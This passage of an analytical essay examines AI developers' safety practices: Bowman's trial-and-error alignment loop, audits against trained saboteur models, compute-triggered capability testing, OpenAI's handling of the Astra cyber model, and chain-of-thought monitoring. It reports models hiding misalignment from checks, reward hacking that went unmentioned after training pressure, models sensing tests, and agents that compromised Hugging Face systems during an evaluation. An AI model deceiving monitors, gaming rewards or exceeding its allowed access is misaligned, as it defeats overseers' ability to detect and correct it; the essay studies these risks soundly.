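If half of the attempts are misaligned and the checks miss 1% of those, the probability is about 1%. If 90% of the attempts are misaligned and the checks miss 5% of those, it is about 31%.

In the first case a model passes after two attempts on average, and in the second after about seven. Seven might well count as a reasonably small number, so the loop could end within the number of attempts that Bowman's first hypothesis predicts, but with nearly a one in three chance that the resulting model is misaligned. Repeated failures would at least give the developer reason to think that p is high.

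The formula treats m as fixed, but repeating the loop can raise it. Every time developers change the training because a check found a problem, they favour models that pass the check, which include some that are only better at getting past it as well as some that really are better.

This example starts from the first case and assumes that the checks catch every visibly misaligned model but none whose misalignment is hidden. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 models would be aligned, 495 would be visibly misaligned and 5 would have hidden misalignment. Each fix then halves the number of visibly misaligned models. The table compares three fixes that align all the models they affect with three that align nine-tenths of them and leave the rest with hidden misalignment.

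| | Before any fix | After three fixes that work fully | After three fixes that hide a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that are misaligned (p) | 50% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Misaligned models that the checks miss (m) | 1% | 7.5% | 44% |
| Chance that a model which passes is misaligned | 1% | 0.5% | 5% |

The miss rate rises in both cases, because the visible problems disappear first. When the fixes work fully, a model that passes is still safer than before. When a tenth of the problems are hidden rather than fixed, a model that passes becomes five times as likely to be misaligned, even though far fewer attempts go wrong and audit results keep improving. This is why Bowman insists on finding the cause of a warning sign.

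He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks he lists could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three checks and bad luck, a handful of repetitions could let a misaligned model through. The more repetitions a developer needs, the more he would like it to add new checks late in the process that earlier fixes could not have trained the model to evade.

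Developers don't know p or m even for present systems. They can get some idea of p from earlier training runs, though Bowman notes that the estimate depends partly on how likely they thought misalignment was to begin with. To estimate m, he proposes that a team with full knowledge of the checks build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. If the team succeeds, the checks need work, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many ways the team didn't try.

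For a new kind of system, both estimates would be much less reliable. Developers would have no earlier training runs from which to judge p. Tests of m would at first rely on misaligned models made by the old methods. Tools for reading one kind of network might find nothing in another because they were designed to detect different signs, so a clean audit would be hard to interpret. Assuming that future systems differ only in degree lets developers carry their estimates over from one model to the next.

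### Limits that Bowman admits

Bowman describes three limits besides the pressure that repeated loops put on the checks. The first is ambiguity, because tests of behaviour can't cleanly separate a mistake from a deliberate pattern, and inspecting a network's internal activity loses information when researchers translate it into concepts such as goals. He wants developers to respond whenever well-informed experts think a model is less aligned than they expected, or see a non-negligible chance of severe misalignment. How deeply developers investigate will also depend on what their competitors are doing.

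Cost also limits the plan. Each return to an earlier stage might mean throwing away a large part of an expensive training run, and good alignment might require enormous amounts of computation or data. In that case, the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time. Yet Bowman's case for trial and error starts from the view that the industry is too competitive and too lightly regulated to wait for a better science of alignment. Developers could follow the plan without waiting many years for that science, but if each repetition is slow, they might need much of that time anyway.

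Finally, Bowman expects the plan to stop working for systems that reason much better than people. Current methods would be less likely to align them, so the trial-and-error loop might never end. If it did end, passing the checks would be weaker evidence of alignment, because a system that understood AI safety better than its developers might find ways around the checks that no human tester had thought of. He hopes that by then early AGI will be doing much of the safety research. The plan therefore has to succeed with AI of roughly human ability, and the commenters on the Checklist doubted that AI would stay at that level for long.

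### How hard alignment turns out to be

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic planned for a range of possibilities about how hard alignment would be. Bowman focuses mainly on what that document calls intermediate difficulty, where ordinary training can go wrong but developers can fix it without a deep breakthrough. If alignment turned out to be easy, most of the checks would be an expensive precaution. In harder cases, he expects the work to be less useful but still worth doing, because it could give developers and governments evidence of the danger.

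That is true only of some hard cases. If most attempts fail and the checks catch the failures (a high p and a low m in the formula), the developer gets a long series of warnings and has good reason to stop. If alignment is hard because models conceal their misalignment well, the checks will find little, and the developer will believe that alignment is easier than it is.

People at Anthropic disagree about how difficult alignment will be. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seem pretty well aligned to him, but that he remains very worried about future ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that opinions of the company should also depend on how difficult alignment is. He considers the company's goal achievable if the problems are difficult but Anthropic's methods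 can solve them, and thinks things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond what those methods can solve.

### Testing the audits

By 2026 Anthropic was auditing its models for misalignment before release, and its researchers had begun to measure how well the audits worked. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit on two harmless models and three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent flagged all three saboteurs and neither of the harmless models.

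The result is encouraging, but it leaves m very uncertain. An audit that misses half of all saboteurs would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The researchers also trained the models to commit sabotage but not to conceal it, so the test covers the kind of misalignment that is easier to detect. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage, and a person had to read the transcripts. That is a problem if audits have to keep up with research that AI is speeding up.

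Companies also discover problems when they use their own models. An October 2026 report listed on Anthropic's *Alignment* page gives examples of unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use.

Bowman's plan allows for mistakes that developers discover after a model is in use, provided they catch them before serious and irreversible harm occurs. Its last step therefore calls for monitoring both inside and outside the company.

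### Time to repeat the loop

Competition may limit how many rounds of trial and error developers can complete. Benton (2026), who left Anthropic for METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He also thinks Anthropic has avoided a more serious incident partly through luck.

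Anthropic has since shown that it will accept some delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei says Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He says no incident prompted the decision, and he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

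This is evidence against the view that a company in a race can't slow down at all. But if six weeks is a very substantial delay, a developer that had to discard several long training runs would need a larger lead or an agreement with its competitors.

### Interpretability work with a shorter horizon

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is important in both of Bowman's essays. In the Checklist, he called it one of Anthropic's main distinguishing bets. He hoped it would supply some of the strongest evidence in the case for a model's safety, and the ultimate aim was, roughly, to prove that a model had some property. The commenter who preferred control gave this less than a 10% chance of reducing the risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. In *Putting up Bumpers*, interpretability has the more modest role of providing several of the imperfect checks and helping to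 find the cause when a check detects a problem.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team made this change over the past year. It had previously concentrated on explaining neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritises catching misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it continues some basic research. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

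Lindsey gives two practical reasons. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch less. Real incidents have also made it necessary to find out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, which is the fourth step of Bowman's loop.

One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds the tool from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the recovered numbers as close as possible to the originals, so a description succeeds only if it preserves information about the model's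 internal activity. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. That matters for Bowman's plan because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test.

The training rewards descriptions for carrying information but does not directly require them to be true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

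With this shorter horizon, the team's research needs today's methods to last only about 18 months, which is much more likely than their lasting until AGI. But the resulting tools are closely fitted to present models. If developers changed to a different kind of system, they would have less general understanding to use in building new tools.

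## Safety tests scheduled by the growth of computation

Bowman's audits look for signs that a model is misaligned. A developer also needs to know how much harm a model could do, either on its own or when used by a criminal, and the companies' frontier safety frameworks set out when to test for this. In the first versions, from 2023 and 2024, the companies planned to repeat the tests each time effective compute grew by a fixed factor. This rule relied on continuity, because if models improve in step with their inputs, a developer can use the growth of those inputs to decide when to test.

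### The first versions

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to schedule safety tests by the growth of computation, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

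OpenAI chose the smallest factor. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), it promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". It set no maximum time between tests, though its Preparedness team had to send a monthly report to an internal Safety Advisory Group.

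The mention of a breakthrough is useful when a developer has found a better method but can't yet measure how much it adds to effective compute, which already takes better algorithms into account. However, OpenAI did not define "major", and a developer may discover that a breakthrough was major only by testing a model that uses it.

The beta graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. These limits applied to forecasts as well as test results, because some safeguards, such as stronger security, take a long time to build.

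OpenAI illustrated this with a hypothetical case in which the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting its models. The team updates its scaling estimates and projects that cybersecurity risk will become critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. The company stops training that model until it has safeguards in place. Although the discovery did not come from added computation, the team still relies on a smooth trend to work out how much time it has.

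### The safety buffer

A developer that tests at intervals may find that a model has already passed the level it was testing for. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore designed their tests to give a warning below the level they considered dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, larger than its fourfold interval between tests, so that training could continue safely during testing. Google DeepMind wanted an "adequate" buffer but did not give a number.

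Suppose that a test first gives a warning when effective compute reaches W, that danger begins at b × W, and that the developer tests after every increase by a factor of k. In the worst case, a model falls just short of W at one test, so the next test comes just short of k × W. If the results take t years and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year in the meantime, the warning arrives in time only if

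k × g^t < b

Anthropic's figures are k = 4 and b = 6, so effective compute can grow by another factor of 1.5 before the test results come too late. At the historical growth rate, where g is about 11.3, Anthropic would have had two months to finish its tests.

The same growth rate determines how often each company would have had to test. The table also gives the testing intervals for two other rates. In one, computation grows threefold a year instead of fourfold, as the estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests. In the other, efficiency doubles every four months instead of every eight.

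| Increase that triggers a test | Growth of 11.3 times a year | Computation grows more slowly (8.5 times a year) | Efficiency grows faster (32 times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.4 months | 3.9 months | 2.4 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 6.9 months | 7.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 8.9 months | 10.1 months | 6.2 months |

At all three rates, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would usually have reached their three-month limits before their compute limits. The compute limits mattered more within a single large training run, where effective compute can grow much faster than the yearly average. For example, a 100-day run that uses computation at a steady rate and ends with ten times the previous model's effective compute would match that model on day 10 and reach two, four, six and eight times its level on days 20, 40, 60 and 80. OpenAI's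 rule would have required tests on days 20, 40 and 80, Anthropic's on day 40, and Google DeepMind's on day 60. A developer that tested only every three months might have run no tests during the tenfold increase.

The buffer protects against steady growth, however fast, as long as the developer tests often enough, but it protects much less against a jump. If a new technique suddenly improves a model as much as multiplying its effective compute by j would, the condition becomes k × j × g^t < b. With Anthropic's figures and instant test results, j must be below 1.5.

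The first reasoning models may have exceeded that. The release of o1-mini alone brought a year's worth of progress, which corresponds to roughly an elevenfold increase in effective compute, nearly twice Anthropic's buffer. The conversion is crude, because the Epoch Capabilities Index measures general ability and compares models from different companies, whereas a buffer concerns one company's progress towards one dangerous skill. But it shows that the buffer left little room for a new source of progress.

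No one could measure b directly either. To know that a warning comes a factor of six before danger, a developer has to know how a dangerous skill will grow in models it hasn't built, and individual skills are much harder to forecast than averages. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the beta, identifies this dependence on forecasts as the biggest danger, because forecasts are most likely to fail when something discontinuous happens. It also warns that a company could treat the requirements as boxes to tick, which would defeat their purpose.

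### What reasoning models changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested estimating effective compute from how well a model predicts text. This estimate works best when most improvement comes from pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a reasoning model much better at hard tasks without making it correspondingly better at predicting ordinary text. A measure of training computation also leaves out gains from using more computation to answer.

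Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) no longer ties tests to a twofold increase in effective compute. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". In the framework, OpenAI calls the earlier way of making models more capable "the previous paradigm".

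Reasoning models fit Google DeepMind's broad definition of the current paradigm, but within about a year of the first one's release, they had made a safety measure outdated. A safeguard that depends on one detail of today's methods can therefore become outdated even if a developer is right that those methods will continue.

Under version 2, OpenAI tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability for which OpenAI does not yet have suitable safeguards. These include every frontier model it plans to release, major new agents for internal use only, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It first runs automated tests that are quick enough to repeat for every release. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates possible danger. Experts can then investigate more deeply, for instance through laboratory studies of whether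 a model helps people do biological work.

This arrangement can catch an improvement from any source, including a better prompt or a new tool. Its weakness is that testing is mostly tied to releases. OpenAI tests a model during development only if its forecasts and its analysis of possible harms suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The choice of which unfinished models to test therefore still depends on forecasts, which rely on the assumption that today's methods will continue.

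Anthropic kept its compute trigger for longer. The second version of its policy, from October 2024, retained the fourfold increase but lengthened the supplementary calendar limit from three months to six. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, largely replaces the compute trigger with a calendar schedule. Under it, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with a further discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model.

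In February 2025, Google DeepMind dropped both of the numbers it had used to schedule tests. It instead intended to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability, and to test more often if progress became too fast for its safety buffer. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities.

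The newer rules are harder to bypass by accident, since a developer can respond to an improvement whatever caused it. But they leave more to the developer's discretion. An inspector with access to a company's computing records could check whether it had tested after a fourfold increase, but would find it much harder to show that the company should have found a capability "meaningful" and didn't.

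The buffer has changed as well. Early policies defined it as an amount of effective compute. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal obligations, though OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Here the buffer depends on the developer's own doubt, so it can be used without knowing how fast capabilities are growing. But its length is unpredictable, because the developer may begin to doubt a model's safety months before the model becomes dangerous, or only afterwards.

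Legal thresholds for training computation, such as 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also rest on the premise that computation is a fair guide to what a model can do. They are cruder than the companies' old triggers because they count raw computation without adjusting for efficiency. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework, unlike the document it wrote for regulators, does not depend on these thresholds.

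### How OpenAI's models approached the critical level

The first major test of the newer rules came in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into prepared computer systems to find hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue, and in December it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High, the lower of the two danger levels in version 2.

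In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Extrapolation worked here much as it was meant to under the frameworks. The score on the exercise had risen steeply, but OpenAI anticipated further gains and had at least two months to prepare.

A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated the company's new models High. OpenAI reported that the two stronger ones, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by themselves.

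Four weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion "last night", based on expert opinion and tests run "over the past few days".

The four weeks between the two announcements do not measure how fast the ability grew, since OpenAI was presumably already training Astra when it released GPT-5.6. It matters more that the warning came from testing Astra itself, when OpenAI was already using the model internally. In the imaginary case from 2023, a forecast gave the company six months' notice, before the dangerous model existed. The August announcement mentions no earlier forecast that Astra would reach Critical.

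### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI quickly tightened the isolation of its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It also arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

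The framework was one reason for it. Another was an incident earlier in the summer, when OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to attack computer systems, so the test itself led to real damage. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results. By then, the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* (2026) places the two-week pause after the incident and links it to the security work that followed. The threshold therefore only partly explains the pause, and the incident may have slowed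 OpenAI as much as the test results did.

One of the new safeguards makes the timing of tests less important. After 7 August OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including during training and evaluation. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as running the models it monitors.

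Periodic tests can miss abilities that a model gains between tests. Continuous monitoring could detect the model using a new ability, even if nobody had expected it. But monitoring needs monitors that can recognise the behaviour and staff who can stop it in time, and both could fail if the model's abilities jumped suddenly.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, it also escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

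The perfect score shows a risk in scheduling tests this way. Once a model scores 100%, the test can show that it has passed a level but not by how much, and it can't detect further progress. A developer that relies on automated tests with preset scores has to keep making harder ones and have them ready before the next model has to be tested.

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first announcement. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI had strengthened its protections against criminals and misaligned behaviour. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

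### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

Under Version 2, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused parts of it, but some training and testing continued under the new controls. On 18 August, after the finding, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

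OpenAI could answer that in early August it had not yet established that Astra was Critical, and that by 1 September, when it had, it also had safeguards it considered sufficient. This reading of the text is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the company's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. If doubt counts, the stricter rule applied from 7 August, and OpenAI needed a Critical standard ready by then or had to stop. Its response was substantial and costly, but it worked out much of what the standard required while development continued, which is what a buffer is meant to prevent.

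The company found the capability before it released the model, which is a success for testing before deployment. But such tests come too late for a danger that begins inside the company. A misaligned model with Astra's skills could have attacked its developer's own systems before anyone had rated it.

### Testing for faster AI research

In November OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was also the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI released outside the company. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024.

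The same system card describes more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. This would threaten any buffer, because a model that hides part of its ability will appear further from danger than it is. For models that deliberately underperform, OpenAI had planned either to find ways to bring out their full ability or to assume a cautious upper limit on it. The second option requires estimating how much the model is hiding.

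Critical self-improvement would be especially hard to detect with scheduled tests. OpenAI specifies two signs of it. The first, which it calls a lagging indicator, is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks) and keeps this up for several months. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would be about three generations further on by the time it could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. The second, a leading indicator, is an AI agent that does research better than human scientists. Recognising such an agent early would give the company more time, but at four weeks a generation, the results of even a one-month test would apply to the previous generation of models.

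## Safeguards that depend on how today's models work

Developers test what a model can do, but they also want to know what it is doing the rest of the time. Three features of current models help with this, though nobody chose them for safety. The models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, they can reason only a little between one fragment of text and the next, and they learn little once training ends. A company could build a model without any of these features and still be working within the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it, since the model would still depend on scale, learning and search.

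### Readable reasoning as a safeguard

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so an overseer may be able to spot problems in advance. A program that passes its tests may look the same whether the model solved the problem or rigged the tests, but the model will often have written down which it meant to do. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to read o3-mini's reasoning on programming tasks and look for *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers did not intend. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o is a weaker model than o3-mini, so the result is encouraging for supervising systems more capable than the available monitors.

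*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint position paper on this kind of monitoring, was published in July 2025. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, who wrote as individuals and not for their employers. Rohin Shah was one of the senior authors, and Bowman endorsed the paper. It argues that a chain of thought can be informative either because a model needs to think out loud or because it simply tends to.

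Transformers need to write down long reasoning because of their design. To produce each fragment of text, the network passes information through a fixed series of layers. Each layer can use what earlier layers worked out, for this fragment and for previous ones, but not what later layers worked out. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down. If a model has 60 layers and writes 1,000 fragments, its longest chain of reasoning could run through 60,000 layers, but it would have to pass through the text at least once every 60 layers or so. The text therefore serves as working memory for long reasoning. People can usually understand it, because the model learned how to use words from human writing.

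Models often reason out loud even when they could work something out silently. Monitors catch some misbehaviour because of this habit, but it is less dependable than a need to reason out loud, because training could weaken it. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far depends on need and how much on habit.

They also leave open whether the worst harms require long reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. But if people routinely trust AI with high-stakes decisions, one bad decision could do great damage without much reasoning. Even on a hard task, the chain of thought might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. The paper therefore recommends using monitoring alongside other safety methods, and warns that a harmless-looking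 chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the model didn't need to write one.

Neither Google DeepMind's plan nor Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* relies on models' readable reasoning alone, so both could still be carried out without it, though with weaker monitoring. In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues list it among several design choices that might make a system safer but reduce its performance. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman expects it to make several of his checks more effective, but only "to the limited extent" that current models produce transparent reasoning.

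This safeguard exists because of a recent change in methods. Before reasoning models, a chain of thought was ordinary output, so training pushed it to look helpful and harmless. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer and not the steps before it, so the steps can include things that the model would not put in an answer. Google DeepMind considers the change that produced reasoning models small enough to count as a continuation of existing methods, but another change of that size could remove the safeguard.

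### How training can make reasoning less informative

Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this could happen without a new kind of network. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning in good English, and earlier research found that language models trained on outcomes can drift away from it. Developers might also reward the reasoning itself for being short, polite or well organised, and the reasoning may then no longer reflect how the model reached its answer.

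Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people can affect both. If developers fix their training tasks each time a monitor finds a shortcut, they may, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal shortcuts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of direct pressure, a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking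 became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

These percentages have different bases, and the first would have been misleading by itself. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left about 11 unmentioned. If actual shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, of which the model mentioned about 80 and left about 46 unmentioned.

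| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 | down 10% |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 | up fourfold |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | up 26% |

A developer who judged progress by the words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse. Google compared this run with a similar one in which it had hidden the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. This suggests that the penalty was the cause. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may be different in larger runs.

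Google DeepMind had foreseen this problem in April 2025, when Shah and colleagues wrote that developers may want to avoid using a monitor as a training signal, since the AI system could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. But elsewhere in the plan they suggest ensuring that a system produces explanations of its actions "that humans approve of". If developers did this by rewarding the explanations, they would create much the same pressure to hide bad behaviour. They could reward only an explanation written afterwards for the user and leave the working notes alone, but the same weights would produce both, so the training could still affect the notes.

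### What the companies say they will protect

According to Dragan and Popa, Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and the accident illustrates why. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites work from OpenAI and Anthropic and reports that frontier developers generally avoid direct pressure on the style or content of the chain of thought. These accounts describe current training and don't commit a company to keeping reasoning readable if a design that writes less of it down performs better. Google's accident also shows that a company can break its own rule by mistake.

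The position paper by Korbak and colleagues recommends that developers measure how monitorable each model is, publish the results in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), and consider them when deciding what to train and deploy. For instance, if reasoning became less informative during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The recommendation is looser than a promise to keep reasoning readable, because a developer could still choose a new architecture without readable reasoning if it explained the decision in the system card.

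They are wary of firm commitments because supervising a model's reasoning might greatly improve its alignment, and a developer could then reasonably accept slightly less informative reasoning text. That is a fair reason not to commit to current practice. But without firm commitments, each company decides for itself how much readability to give up, while its competitors may be gaining from giving up more.

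Measurement has improved since then. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed having a language model grade reasoning on *legibility*, meaning whether a person can follow it, and *coverage*, meaning whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Anwar and colleagues use these grades, each from 0 to 4, and combine them as

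M = √(L × C)

where L is legibility and C is coverage. Perfectly clear reasoning that leaves out most of the steps, with L = 4 and C = 1, scores only 2.

New benchmarks can arrive too late for the models that need them. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. A model that has this ability may not use it by default. Anwar and colleagues cite Google's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when instructed to.

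### Restoring lost readability

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should do more than leave the chain of thought alone, and should train models to make it informative. Their method has a model answer the same question several times and rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For an output o that followed reasoning z, the reward is

r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | z) − log p̄(o)]

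Here |o| is the length of the output o, p(o | z) is the probability the model gives o after the reasoning z, and p̄(o) is the average probability it gives o across all the reasoning it produced for the question. If the output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% on average, the bracket equals log 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning makes no difference to what the model does, the reward is zero.

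Training focuses on the least informative reasoning. A further penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, so that its words keep their usual meaning. The reward doesn't depend on any monitor's verdict, which removes the most obvious incentive for the model to tailor its reasoning to the monitor.

In one experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, to reason more briefly. Its monitorability score on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Their method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

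The researchers also tested the repair on a smaller model. Earlier training against a monitor had taught this model to cheat on programming tasks without saying so. Before the repair, it cheated 86% of the time and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards, it cheated 27% of the time and the monitor caught 37%. When the researchers just trained the model to write more, the monitor caught only 4%, so longer reasoning explains little of the gain.

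These results suggest that a mistake like Google's need not be permanent. The method still leaves most of the remaining cheating undetected, and Anwar and colleagues say it isn't yet known how well the gains survive further training. The method also needs a chain of thought, so it can't help with a model that reasons without one.

### Designs that reason without writing

Researchers have already built small models of that kind. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed a model that feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back in as its next input, instead of writing a fragment of text. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a network that runs the same block of layers many times before it writes anything. People call this *latent reasoning* because the intermediate steps stay inside the network as numbers.

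A model would lose less of its work at each step if it passed on lists of numbers directly instead of text, because text carries less information. Choosing one fragment of text from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each could hold up to 64,000 bits, although a network would use only part of that.

When a Transformer learns from existing text, the whole text is available from the start, so the network can process every fragment at once. If each step depends on the internal result of the one before, the computer has to take the steps in order, which makes training slower. This is one reason why nearly all frontier models still use text as their working memory. A company that found a way around this engineering obstacle would have a strong commercial reason to switch.

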